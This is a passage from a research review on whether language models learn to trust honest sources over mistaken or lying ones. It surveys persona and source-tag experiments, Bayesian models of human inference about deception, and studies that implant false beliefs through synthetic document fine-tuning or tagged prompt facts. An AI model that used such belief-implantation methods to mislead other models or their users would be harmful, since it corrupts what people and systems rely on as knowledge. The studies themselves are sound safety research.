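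For real models to learn this way, false claims have to cluster in real documents. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 news articles, in which annotators had labelled 2% of the events as certainly false. Two such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. But this label marks an event that, according to the article, didn't happen, such as a cancelled summit, and a journalist can report a cancellation accurately. The figures are therefore weak evidence that false claims cluster.

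Training a model to predict text does not in itself favour truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The paper measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all possible wrong ones. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors were random and 49% when they followed one consistent false rule. Solutions that followed one other false rule were slightly less probable than correct ones, but in general a consistent mistake was about as easy to learn as a correct method. A network may therefore model an author with a coherent set of false beliefs just as well as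 a reliable one.

### The persona hypothesis

Language models often seem to distinguish truth from falsehood, even if truth has no special status in training. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that this is possible because truthful authors resemble each other. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, share a formal style and many beliefs. A model could group such sources into a "truthful persona", infer from a passage whether its author belongs to the group, and continue the text accordingly. Under this hypothesis, the method works only if the truthful authors in the training data have features in common.

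Joshi and colleagues tested the second part in an artificial world of arithmetic. Each line of the training data gives an agent's name and an equation with invented operators, each of which has a true and a false meaning. For example, if the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, "3 op 2" equals 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Truthful agents use the true meaning of each operator with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and untruthful agents with a probability between 0 and 0.2. In a comparison world without personas, each agent is truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent is reliable overall.

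The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on both worlds, with four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. They then trained probes on half of the operators to predict, just before the answer, whether the network would answer truthfully, and tested them on the other half. The probes scored higher in the world with a truthful group, whatever the number of operators, and their scores varied more in the other world.

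A further experiment tested whether a network would use an agent's truthfulness with some operators to predict its truthfulness with another. Seven agents used four operators, but the training data never showed four of the agents using the last operator. When the other three agents formed truthful and untruthful groups, the network predicted that the most truthful of the four would get the last operator right and the least truthful would get it wrong. Without such groups, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted that the most truthful agent would get the last operator wrong, because the most similar agent in the training data had done so.

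Joshi and colleagues also found that the network computed both answers before choosing one. Just before the answer, probes recovered the relevant digit of the true answer in 92 to 100% of cases and that of the false answer in 79 to 96%, depending on the agent. Control probes for the answers to unrelated operators reached at most 48% and 25% respectively. So when the network gives an unreliable agent's false answer, it may still have computed the true one.

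These results support the idea that shared features help a network generalise about its authors, but the arithmetic world is easier than real text in one respect, because every line begins with the agent's name. The network has to learn each agent's record and group similar agents together, but it doesn't have to infer from the writing who the author is. The researchers also assigned the labels "true" and "false" to the two interpretations at random, so for the network the agents are just two groups that disagree, much like the encyclopedia's A-type and B-type authors.

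### Tests of the persona hypothesis on Alpaca

To test the first part of the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, questions from TruthfulQA, a set whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. Before Alpaca began its answer, a probe on its activations for the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false positives and false negatives, peaked at about 65%. A probe on the activations for the general instruction before the question did no better than chance.

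The researchers suggest that Alpaca had detected the question's style or a false assumption in it. They checked that the topic alone didn't explain the result, and the probe beat chance in five of the six largest categories. But the probe may also have detected the question's difficulty, which would predict errors without any inference about an author. It also predicted the truth of Alpaca's own answer rather than the honesty of the person asking.

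They also fine-tuned Alpaca (trained it further on a small set of examples) using truthful answers to 80% of the questions, then tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before fine-tuning and 74% afterwards. Training on false answers lowered that share.

| Alpaca's further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
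|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| Ordinary search questions (MS MARCO) | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Training Alpaca on ordinary questions and answers did not make it more truthful, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. A fifth of the data worked about as well as four fifths, which suggests that the training brought out something Alpaca already had. Alpaca also became more truthful on categories of questions that the researchers had left out of training.

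The evidence is weaker outside TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Untruthful training lowered it by much more. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn to say "no" more often without learning anything about truth. They also caution that their experiments don't show which features define the truthful persona, or whether those features are superficial and merely accompany true statements.

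An older experiment with TruthfulQA changed only the prompt. As Andreas recounts, Lin, Hilton and Evans used a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully, and included some truthful answers to unrelated questions. The share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to less than 20%. Andreas takes this as evidence that models can infer an author's goal and act on it. But the Professor Smith prompt stated the professor's goal outright, so the model had little to infer. The conspiracy prompt is better evidence because it gave the model only examples. Both results could still come from imitating the surrounding text, and both date from a generation of models long out of use.

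### Mistaken authors and liars

In these artificial worlds, networks learned hidden facts about the source of a text from prediction alone, and in several cases used them, but none of the worlds allows a network to learn to tell a liar from someone who is mistaken. Suppose an agent in the arithmetic world writes "3 op 2 = 1" nine times out of ten, when the true answer is 5. The agent may have misunderstood the operator, or may know the answer and want to mislead. Any amount of data would fit both explanations equally well, as with the two reviewers who follow the same template.

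For a model to learn to tell lies from mistakes, the artificial authors would need beliefs that can differ from what they write, and a reason to mislead some readers but not others. For example, an author who gives wrong answers only to rivals is probably lying, while one who gives everyone the same wrong answer is probably mistaken. No published experiment appears to have trained a model from scratch on text by authors who lie selectively like this, and then looked for a representation of their intent.

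Poker offers a partial test of whether models infer honesty, because a bluff is an attempt to make opponents believe something false. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on more than two million simulated six-player hands, with players of varying styles. A nonlinear probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy. Another probe's estimates of a player's chance of winning correlated with the simulated values at 0.59. But both probes concerned the strength of the cards, not the intention behind a bet. The simulated players bet according to their estimated chances of winning and some rules of thumb, so it isn't clear how much they bluffed.

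Avalon and Werewolf are party games in which some players lie to hide which side they are on. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made models better at working out players' hidden sides from what they said and how they voted. These models had been trained on a great deal of human text before the reinforcement learning began, so their improvement doesn't show what a model would learn about liars from prediction alone.

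## Fine-tuning experiments on whether models learn more from reliable sources

The experiments with artificial authors mostly test how a network interprets a text in its input. A separate question is how much of a text's content a model stores in its parameters during training. Suppose a model trains on a paid review that says a blender will last thirty years. The model could learn that paid reviews make such claims, or it could learn that the blender lasts thirty years and later tell a user so. Either lesson would make the review easier to predict, so the pressure to predict that review doesn't by itself determine which one the model learns. A model that took honesty into account would learn the claim as fact from an honest reviewer but not from a paid one.

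### Random tags that stand for sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with two invented sources. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia base model on facts about 4,000 famous people. In most of the data, a random string (an alias) replaced the person's name. Two other random strings, called tags, stood for a reliable source and an unreliable one. Each source's definitions consisted of its tag, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that, according to source qwerty, xyz is Cleopatra.

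In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases and on questions with answers, all as separate documents. When the reliable source defined an alias, the answers were true of the person it named. If xyz stood for a queen, for example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The answers never matched the unreliable source's definitions. That source might define abc as Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the UK. Only the reliable source's definitions therefore helped the model predict the answers.

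The second stage contained only definitions, with new aliases for new people. Nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and the training loss was essentially the same for both tags. But when the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers agreed with the reliable source's definitions more often than with the unreliable source's. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage had changed how the model learned in the second. They describe the differences as small but significant, based on 20 runs with fresh random strings. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model was less accurate overall, but the gap between the sources was wider.

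The model learned less from the unreliable source than from the reliable one. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable definition than on aliases with no definition, so it had still learned some of the false definitions.

The researchers also varied how reliable the sources were. When each source was right half the time, the model treated them the same. It favored the more reliable source more strongly as the tags better indicated which definitions were true. When the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the other only 5%, the model absorbed the first source's rare false definitions more than the second source's rare true ones. An ideal reader would have done the opposite, because the training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

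On the direct question about names, the model did better with a third tag, which first appeared in the second stage, than with the reliable tag. A reader who had learned to trust one source and distrust another should trust a new source to a degree somewhere in between. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure how to explain this result. When they trained the model on the data from both stages together, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model distinguishes between two familiar sources than that it places sources on a general scale of trust.

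### Why a tag might change what a model learns

The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. Small models may not contain enough information about Socrates to detect that an answer contradicts the definition. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and in the larger GPT-Neo models.

The effect of the tag was weaker when the researchers used larger batches, the groups of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. It practically vanished with nearly all the data in one batch. This fits one of their two proposed mechanisms, gradient alignment. A gradient gives the direction in which an example pushes the parameters during training. After the first stage, the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those of the matching questions, so training on such a definition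 would also move the model towards the right answers. Earlier work found that training in small batches tends to lead to parameters at which the gradients of different batches agree. However, the models also performed worse on everything as batches grew, so the batch-size result doesn't establish the cause.

The other proposed mechanism is selective retrieval, in which the model stores the two sources' definitions slightly differently and learns to look up only the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained probes on the model's activations during a question to predict which tag had come with the alias's definition. With the standard word order, the probes failed. This is some evidence that, while answering, the model doesn't recall which source it learned from. It may instead discount the unreliable source during training, without storing the reason.

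The effect was clear only when the person's name came last in the definition, probably for two reasons. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", so when the name came before the alias, they couldn't answer well regardless of the tag. And a model that reads from left to right processes the name before it reaches a tag at the end, so the tag can't affect how it processes the name.

### Newspapers, novels and agreement with the majority

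Real documents carry no random tags, but their style gives some evidence of where they come from. For *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies in different styles. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both, then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would favour each style 50% of the time.

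| Styles of the two biographies | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The model still preferred newspapers over novels (64.8%) when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so a simple match in style doesn't explain the preference. However, the model favoured the novel's version of more than a third of the facts.

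Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a style because its claims usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and added neutral texts that supported one group or the other. When both groups had equal support, the model had almost no preference. As the support became more uneven, the model increasingly favoured the group with more of it, even on people the neutral texts didn't cover. Similarly, the model's preference for newspaper style over novels disappeared when both had equal support, and reversed when the novels had nine times as much.

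Agreement with the majority is a reasonable guide to accuracy if most sources are independent and well informed, but it is a poor guide to honesty. A hundred copies of one press release would make its publisher look reliable and an honest reporter who contradicted it look unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly worry that widespread conspiracy theories could teach a model to trust the wrong sources.

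### Training on documents that are labelled false

A model should find a plain warning easier to use than a subtle difference in style. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) studied synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that all assume the same false claim. The experiments usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. This often produced beliefs that the model applied to related problems and defended in argument.

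In one variation, every document began with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another added a summary of which parts were false. These warnings weakened belief in egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models could understand the warnings, since they easily recognised that the documents were false when asked whether to trust them. They either didn't use this ability during training or absorbed the claims despite it.

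The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference either. Belief stayed the same when Slocum and colleagues replaced them with well-known ones or believable invented ones, or removed them. The two experiments measure different things, which may explain the apparent conflict with the preference for newspapers. Li and colleagues set two sources against each other with equal numbers of texts, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents that all agreed. Belief in the latter experiments typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a modest discount for weak sources might not show up at 40,000. Still, a careful reader would be unlikely to treat 40,000 documents with the same warning as 40,000 independent sources.

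One instruction did prevent the model from believing the false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained it on chats in which a system prompt (text that sets up the conversation) called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the facts. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If so, the separation between the model's roles prevented belief, which doesn't require the model to judge the documents' author.

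Putting a meaningless tag on synthetic documents can limit how much training on them distorts a model's unrelated beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, took post-trained models, trained them further on synthetic documents, and then asked them whether various unrelated things were real. The average probability that Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%. They then put a fixed tag before every training document, without training the model to produce the tag. Belief in well-known fictional things fell from 52% to 26%, and belief in newly made-up ones from 59% to 28%. The tag also weakened the behaviour that the documents were meant to instil, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. It seems to have kept what the model learned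 from the documents partly separate from its other knowledge. Slocum and colleagues used a similar tag in their main experiments and still implanted the target beliefs, so such a tag doesn't work as a sign that the documents are false.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to believe false statements that appear inside a tag. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document was preceded by its false fact inside a "facts" tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked simple questions about it, counting an answer as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. The original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In the trained model's middle layers, words such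 as "false" and "wrong" were about as rare for tagged falsehoods as for true facts. The training documents had reliably treated the tagged fact as true, and the model extended this to facts it had never seen.

Explicit labels work better when the model has to produce the correction. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, paired each of 1,611 false claims from fact-checkers with a correction. They fine-tuned four post-trained models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on a mix of these pairs and about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers. The average rejection rate on 200 false claims left out of training rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Training on health claims alone produced rejection rates of 84% for health, 69% for science and 62% for politics.

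This doesn't contradict the results with warnings, because Slocum and colleagues trained the model to predict the false text itself, while Raza and colleagues trained it to reject the claim. The gain may also not reflect better judgement of truth or sources, since a model that had only become more likely to reject claims would score higher too. Raza and colleagues leave the risk of rejecting too many claims for future work.

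### Web addresses as source labels

Most web pages come with an address, which provides a more natural label for pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put the address before each page's text. In another version, they replaced each address with a random string. Models trained with either kind of label had the same average benchmark score, 56.7. The labels seem to help by showing which pages belong together, without the model needing to recognise a name like Wikipedia.

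In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with page URLs on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for a page's educational quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), supplying only part of the URL worked less well than supplying all of it.

A model could still be learning how reliable each site is. The tags in the experiment on Pythia were random strings too, and the model learned from the data how reliable each one was. Large sites give a model many documents to learn from. In one corpus, the 0.2% of addresses with the most documents accounted for 42% of the total. But benchmark scores and training speed don't show whether a model believes a careful site more than a careless one when they disagree. Knowing the site also helps a model predict its vocabulary, layout and subject matter, which could explain the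 whole benefit.

### A useful source and an honest one

Even the clearest of these results, the one with random tags, can occur without a model judging an author. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced it in an image classifier trained on grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern of pixels at the top of each grid as the tag. The classifier learned more from grids with the useful pattern, although nobody had made them to inform or mislead.

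The researchers also suggest that the model may have learned to read the tags as something like "is" and "is not". The "unreliable" source would then have told the truth every time, because abc really isn't Socrates. They tried these words as tags, without the first stage of training. The model learned more from "is" than from "is not" when they asked for names, but not when they asked about attributes such as a person's country. As with the agents in the artificial world of arithmetic, the data can't show whether an unreliable source is lying or mistaken.

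To separate honesty from usefulness, an experiment would need a source whose accuracy depends on its interests. For example, a manufacturer's website might give a blender's dimensions correctly but exaggerate how long it lasts. A model that tracked the manufacturer's motive should learn the dimensions and discount the lifespan, even for a new product. A model that had only learned how useful the site was overall would discount both claims or neither.

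## How people infer goals and honesty, and the Bayesian models that describe it

A person reading a blender manufacturer's website would usually believe the stated dimensions but doubt the stated lifespan. Making that distinction requires some idea of why the manufacturer made each claim. Psychologists have built models of such inferences that are precise enough to predict people's ratings, and researchers now use some of these models to evaluate language models.

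### Inferring a goal from a route

The simplest of these models concern movement. An agent with a goal plans a route to it, so an observer can work backwards and ask which goal would make the route sensible. This is called inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it as Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

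The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results need rescaling to add up to 1. The last term is the prior, and the one before it is the likelihood, which comes from a model of planning in which every step carries a penalty. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where an action has a higher value if reaching the goal that way incurs a smaller total penalty. The agent nearly always takes the best route when β is high and moves at random when β is zero.

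Suppose a wall with a gap stands between an agent and two exits, A and B. Going around the wall instead of through the gap adds two steps on the way to B but none on the way to A. If β is 1 and each step reduces utility by 1, an agent heading for B goes around with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, and an agent heading for A does so with probability 0.5. If both exits were equally likely beforehand, seeing the agent go around raises the probability that it is heading for A from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.12), or about 0.81, because an agent heading for B would probably have used the gap.

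Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. Sixteen participants watched dots, described as intelligent aliens, move towards one of three marked goals on a grid containing a wall, sometimes with a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 animations, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a model in which aliens occasionally change their goal. The correlation was 0.82 for a model with fixed goals, because it had to treat every change of direction as noise.

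However, a crude rule did nearly as well. Under this rule, an alien's goal was whatever it had last moved towards, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings. The rule worked because most routes were fairly direct. It failed when an alien had gone around the wall despite the gap and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. In these cases, people thought A was nearly twice as likely as B, but the rule gave the two about equal probability.

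Another experiment distinguished between the explanations more clearly. After watching an alien reach its goal by one or more routes, 23 participants predicted which route it would take from a new starting point. They inferred that the alien meant to stop somewhere along the way when the detour was long and when it passed through the same place from different starting points. An inverse-planning model that included such intermediate goals correlated with their predictions at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the last-move rule. A writer who mentions the same brand of blender whatever the topic gives readers similar evidence of a purpose.

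### Beliefs and desires together

The aliens could see the whole maze, so observers only had to infer their goals. Honesty also depends on what a person believes. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) therefore modelled agents who might be mistaken. This approach is part of Bayesian theory of mind, which treats understanding another mind as Bayesian inference about its beliefs and desires.

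In one of their scenarios, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. For a single action, the model's calculation is

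P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

From right to left, the terms give the observer's prior, what the student can see, how seeing it changes his beliefs, and how he acts on his beliefs and desires. Because the terms are multiplied, the observer's conclusion about what the student wanted affects the one about what he believed. Andreas's equations for an author have the same structure, with an utterance in place of a step.

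Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The full model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A model that assumed the student already knew where every truck was had a correlation of 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A weighted combination of simple motion cues, with its ten weights fitted to the ratings, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62).

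In the next experiment, which was closer to reading, 176 participants couldn't see where three food carts stood and had to work it out from the movements of someone who could. The Bayesian model had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers, compared with 0.61 for a model based on motion cues, even though that model had 48 fitted weights. People can evidently learn about the world by inferring what another person has seen, much as a reader learns about a blender from a reviewer who has used it. But the person looking for food wasn't trying to influence anyone. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) moved closer to cases where someone is, by applying inverse planning to whether one agent is helping or hindering another.

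### From actions to words

Choosing words is also an action. The rational speech act framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, models a listener who asks why a speaker chose these words and not others. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, describe it in three steps, where w is the state of the world and u an utterance:

Literal listener: P_L0(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise

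Speaker: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w))

Pragmatic listener: P_L1(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w)

The literal listener only rules out whatever contradicts the utterance. The speaker prefers utterances with a high utility U, which is commonly the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would assign to the truth after hearing the utterance. The pragmatic listener infers what would have led the speaker to choose that utterance.

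Suppose someone owns either a dog or an elephant, with equal probability, and can say "my pet barks" or "my pet is a mammal". After hearing "mammal", the literal listener gives each animal a probability of 0.5. With β at 1, a dog owner would say "mammal" one time out of three, while an elephant owner would always say it because "barks" would be false. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the elephant a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

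Listeners who make this inference assume that the speaker is trying to be informative, and a speaker who palters exploits that assumption. Mary's remark about her ex-boyfriend's mononucleosis misleads John because he expects that she would have said so if she had seen the man. A listener who reasons well but assumes the speaker is cooperative can be easier to mislead than one who takes words literally. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues model listeners who guard against this. In one of their examples, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

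Other versions give the speaker more than one goal. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, describe a model of politeness that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020. A speaker has to comment on a friend's cake or poem, and a number φ sets the balance between informing the friend (φ = 1) and pleasing them (φ = 0). A listener who doesn't know φ infers it together with the speaker's true opinion s:

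P(s, φ | u) ∝ P_S(u | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ)

The result is a posterior over both the speaker's goals and the quality of the cake. Participants asked to be both informative and kind often chose indirect phrases, such as "not amazing" for a terrible cake. The study measured what speakers chose to say, so it doesn't test whether listeners infer φ correctly.

Listeners need to reason differently about a speaker who is trying to persuade them. If a seller's only argument for a blender is that its box is sturdy, the seller probably has no better one, so the argument can make a buyer less keen. According to *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), weak evidence should backfire like this only if the listener expects the speaker to be trying to persuade and to prefer the strongest evidence available. In an experiment called the Stick Contest, a model of such a listener explained people's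 judgements better than the alternatives did.

### Ignorance and bad intent

People depend heavily on communication but can be misinformed by accident or on purpose. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans therefore have a set of cognitive mechanisms for judging what others tell them. This capacity, which they call epistemic vigilance, involves judging whether a speaker knows the subject and why they are talking about it. Motivational vigilance is the part that assesses the speaker's intentions and incentives.

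Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a model that infers knowledge and intent together. An informant tells a child the name of an object. The child wants to know the true name (s), whether the informant is knowledgeable (k), and whether the informant is trying to help or to hinder (h). After hearing the label l, the child's posterior is

P(s, k, h | l) ∝ P(l | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

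The likelihood has two parts, one for what the informant believes and one for what the informant says. A knowledgeable informant believes the true name, while an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. A helpful informant chooses the label most likely to lead the child to the informant's own belief, and a deceptive one avoids that label. The informant therefore has a hidden belief that can differ from what the informant says. The agents in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic world had no such belief.

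In this model, being wrong every time is a sign of knowledge. With four possible names, an ignorant informant guesses right a quarter of the time. If a knowledgeable deceiver never gives the right name, ten wrong answers in a row have a probability of 1 from the deceiver and 0.056 from the ignorant informant, a likelihood ratio of about 18. But this depends on treating ignorance as independent guesses. Someone with a single misconception, such as a misunderstood arithmetic operator, would also be wrong every time, and the model would wrongly classify them as a deceiver.

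Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four published experiments on four-year-olds. In one, two people named familiar objects, one more accurately than the other, and the children then chose which of them to ask about a new object. The children clearly preferred someone who had always been right to someone who had always been wrong, but had little or no preference between informants who were right 75% and 25% of the time. In another, a puppet warned that an informant was "a big liar" before the informant pointed to one of two cups. The children tended to choose the other cup.

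One set of parameters fitted all four experiments, with a prior bias of 0.6 towards thinking that people are knowledgeable and 0.6 towards thinking that they are helpful. Simpler models with only knowledge or only intent didn't reproduce the results. Shafto and colleagues attribute the differences between three- and four-year-olds to a change in how helpful children expect people to be. Eaves later modelled a much wider range of ages and found that reasoning about intent develops clearly, while reasoning about knowledge hardly changes. The cups experiment shows that four-year-olds can use a warning about intent, but it doesn't show whether they would have spotted the liar without one.

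### Lies designed for an audience

A skilled liar considers what the listener will believe, rather than merely avoiding the truth. In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) studied this with a game in which a sender sees a true value k and reports a value k*, which may be false. The sender earns more for larger reports if the receiver accepts them. The receiver can call out a lie, but is penalized for a false accusation.

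The receiver's expected value for challenging a report sums over everything the truth might be:

EV_R(challenge | k*) ∝ Σ_k U_R(challenge; k*, k) × P_S(k* | k) × P(k)

Here U_R is the receiver's payoff, P_S is the probability that a sender who saw k would report k*, and P(k) is how common k is. Suppose the report is 9, the highest possible value, and a fifth of the senders who see something lower claim to have seen 9. If 9 occurs 30% of the time, about a third of the reports of 9 are lies. If it occurs 1% of the time, 95% are. So even when senders are equally dishonest, how much a receiver should trust a report depends heavily on how common the reported value is.

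The sender makes a corresponding calculation using the probability that the receiver will challenge each report. Each player's best choice depends on the other's, so the reasoning could go on forever. Oey and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each player expects opponents to reason a limited number of steps, with some numbers of steps more likely than others. A receiver who reasons zero steps challenges at random, and one who reasons one step assumes that the sender expects random challenges.

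In the experiments, senders adjusted the size of their lies to what was plausible in the game, and receivers adjusted which claims they challenged. If senders were held back only by their own discomfort, they would have added a similar amount to the truth whatever the receiver believed, and if they thought receivers guessed at random, they would always have told the largest lie. Senders also fitted their lies to what they thought the receiver believed, even when they knew the receiver was wrong. This is the best evidence that they were reasoning about another mind, because a rule based only on the sender's own beliefs wouldn't produce it.

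The better a liar adapts to the audience, the closer they come to the perfect liar among the reviewers, whose text gives no clue.

### Advice from someone who earns a commission

Most advice comes from people who are neither fully cooperative nor simply opponents. A friend may want you to have a good credit card and also want the referral bonus. Oktar and colleagues model such a speaker with a joint reward for each action a that the listener might take:

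R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

R_L is the listener's reward and R_S the speaker's. The benevolence weight λ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about their own reward, to 1, for one who cares only about the listener's. The speaker then chooses an utterance by imagining a naive listener who takes it at face value:

P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) ∝ exp{β_S × Σ_a R_joint(a) × π_L0(a | u)}

Here π_L0(a | u) is the probability that the naive listener takes action a after hearing u, and β_S is the sharpness of the speaker's choice. The vigilant listener inverts this choice:

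P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

If the listener doesn't know the speaker's incentive or benevolence, they average over the possibilities.

In one example, a speaker either recommends a product or stays silent, and earns a commission of 1 if the listener buys. The product is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the listener, and silence is worth 0 to both. The naive listener buys exactly when the speaker recommends the product, and β_S is 2.

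Recommending a good product gives the speaker a joint reward of λ + (1 − λ) = 1. For a bad product, the reward is −λ + (1 − λ) = 1 − 2λ, which is −0.8 for a caring speaker (λ = 0.9) and 0.8 for a selfish one (λ = 0.1). Silence has a reward of 0, so the speaker recommends the product with probability e^(2R)/(e^(2R) + 1), where R is the joint reward for recommending it.

| Benevolence weight λ | Probability of recommending a good product | Probability of recommending a bad product | Probability that a recommended product is good |
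|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The selfish speaker's advice is nearly useless because they would recommend the product either way. Raising the commission to 10 lowers the last column for the caring speaker from 0.84 to 0.64, so even a caring speaker's advice becomes less useful if the commission is large enough. Removing the commission raises the selfish speaker's figure only from 0.51 to 0.55, because a speaker who earns no commission and doesn't care about the listener has little reason to choose carefully.

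The listener can also use the same equations to infer the speaker's motive from the advice. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker's λ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, buys the recommended product, and finds that it is bad. The probability that the speaker is selfish rises from 0.5 to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.17), or 0.83. If the product is good, the probability stays at 0.5, because both kinds of speaker recommend good products equally often.

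After a first experiment with 77 people, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tested the model on 626 people. They imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a credit card in return for a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Other scenarios involved houses and medicines. Participants rated the recommended option and, separately, how much each person cared about them and how attractive each bonus was. Trust fell as the bonus grew, but it fell less when the recommender seemed to care about the participant.

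Across the 16 combinations of person and incentive, the model's average predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94 to 0.99. The mean correlation for individual participants was 0.60, so the averages make people look more consistent than they are. The model received each speaker's λ and incentive from the participants' ratings, so the experiment is good evidence about how people use a known motive when judging advice, but it doesn't show how well they infer a hidden motive from a speaker's words.

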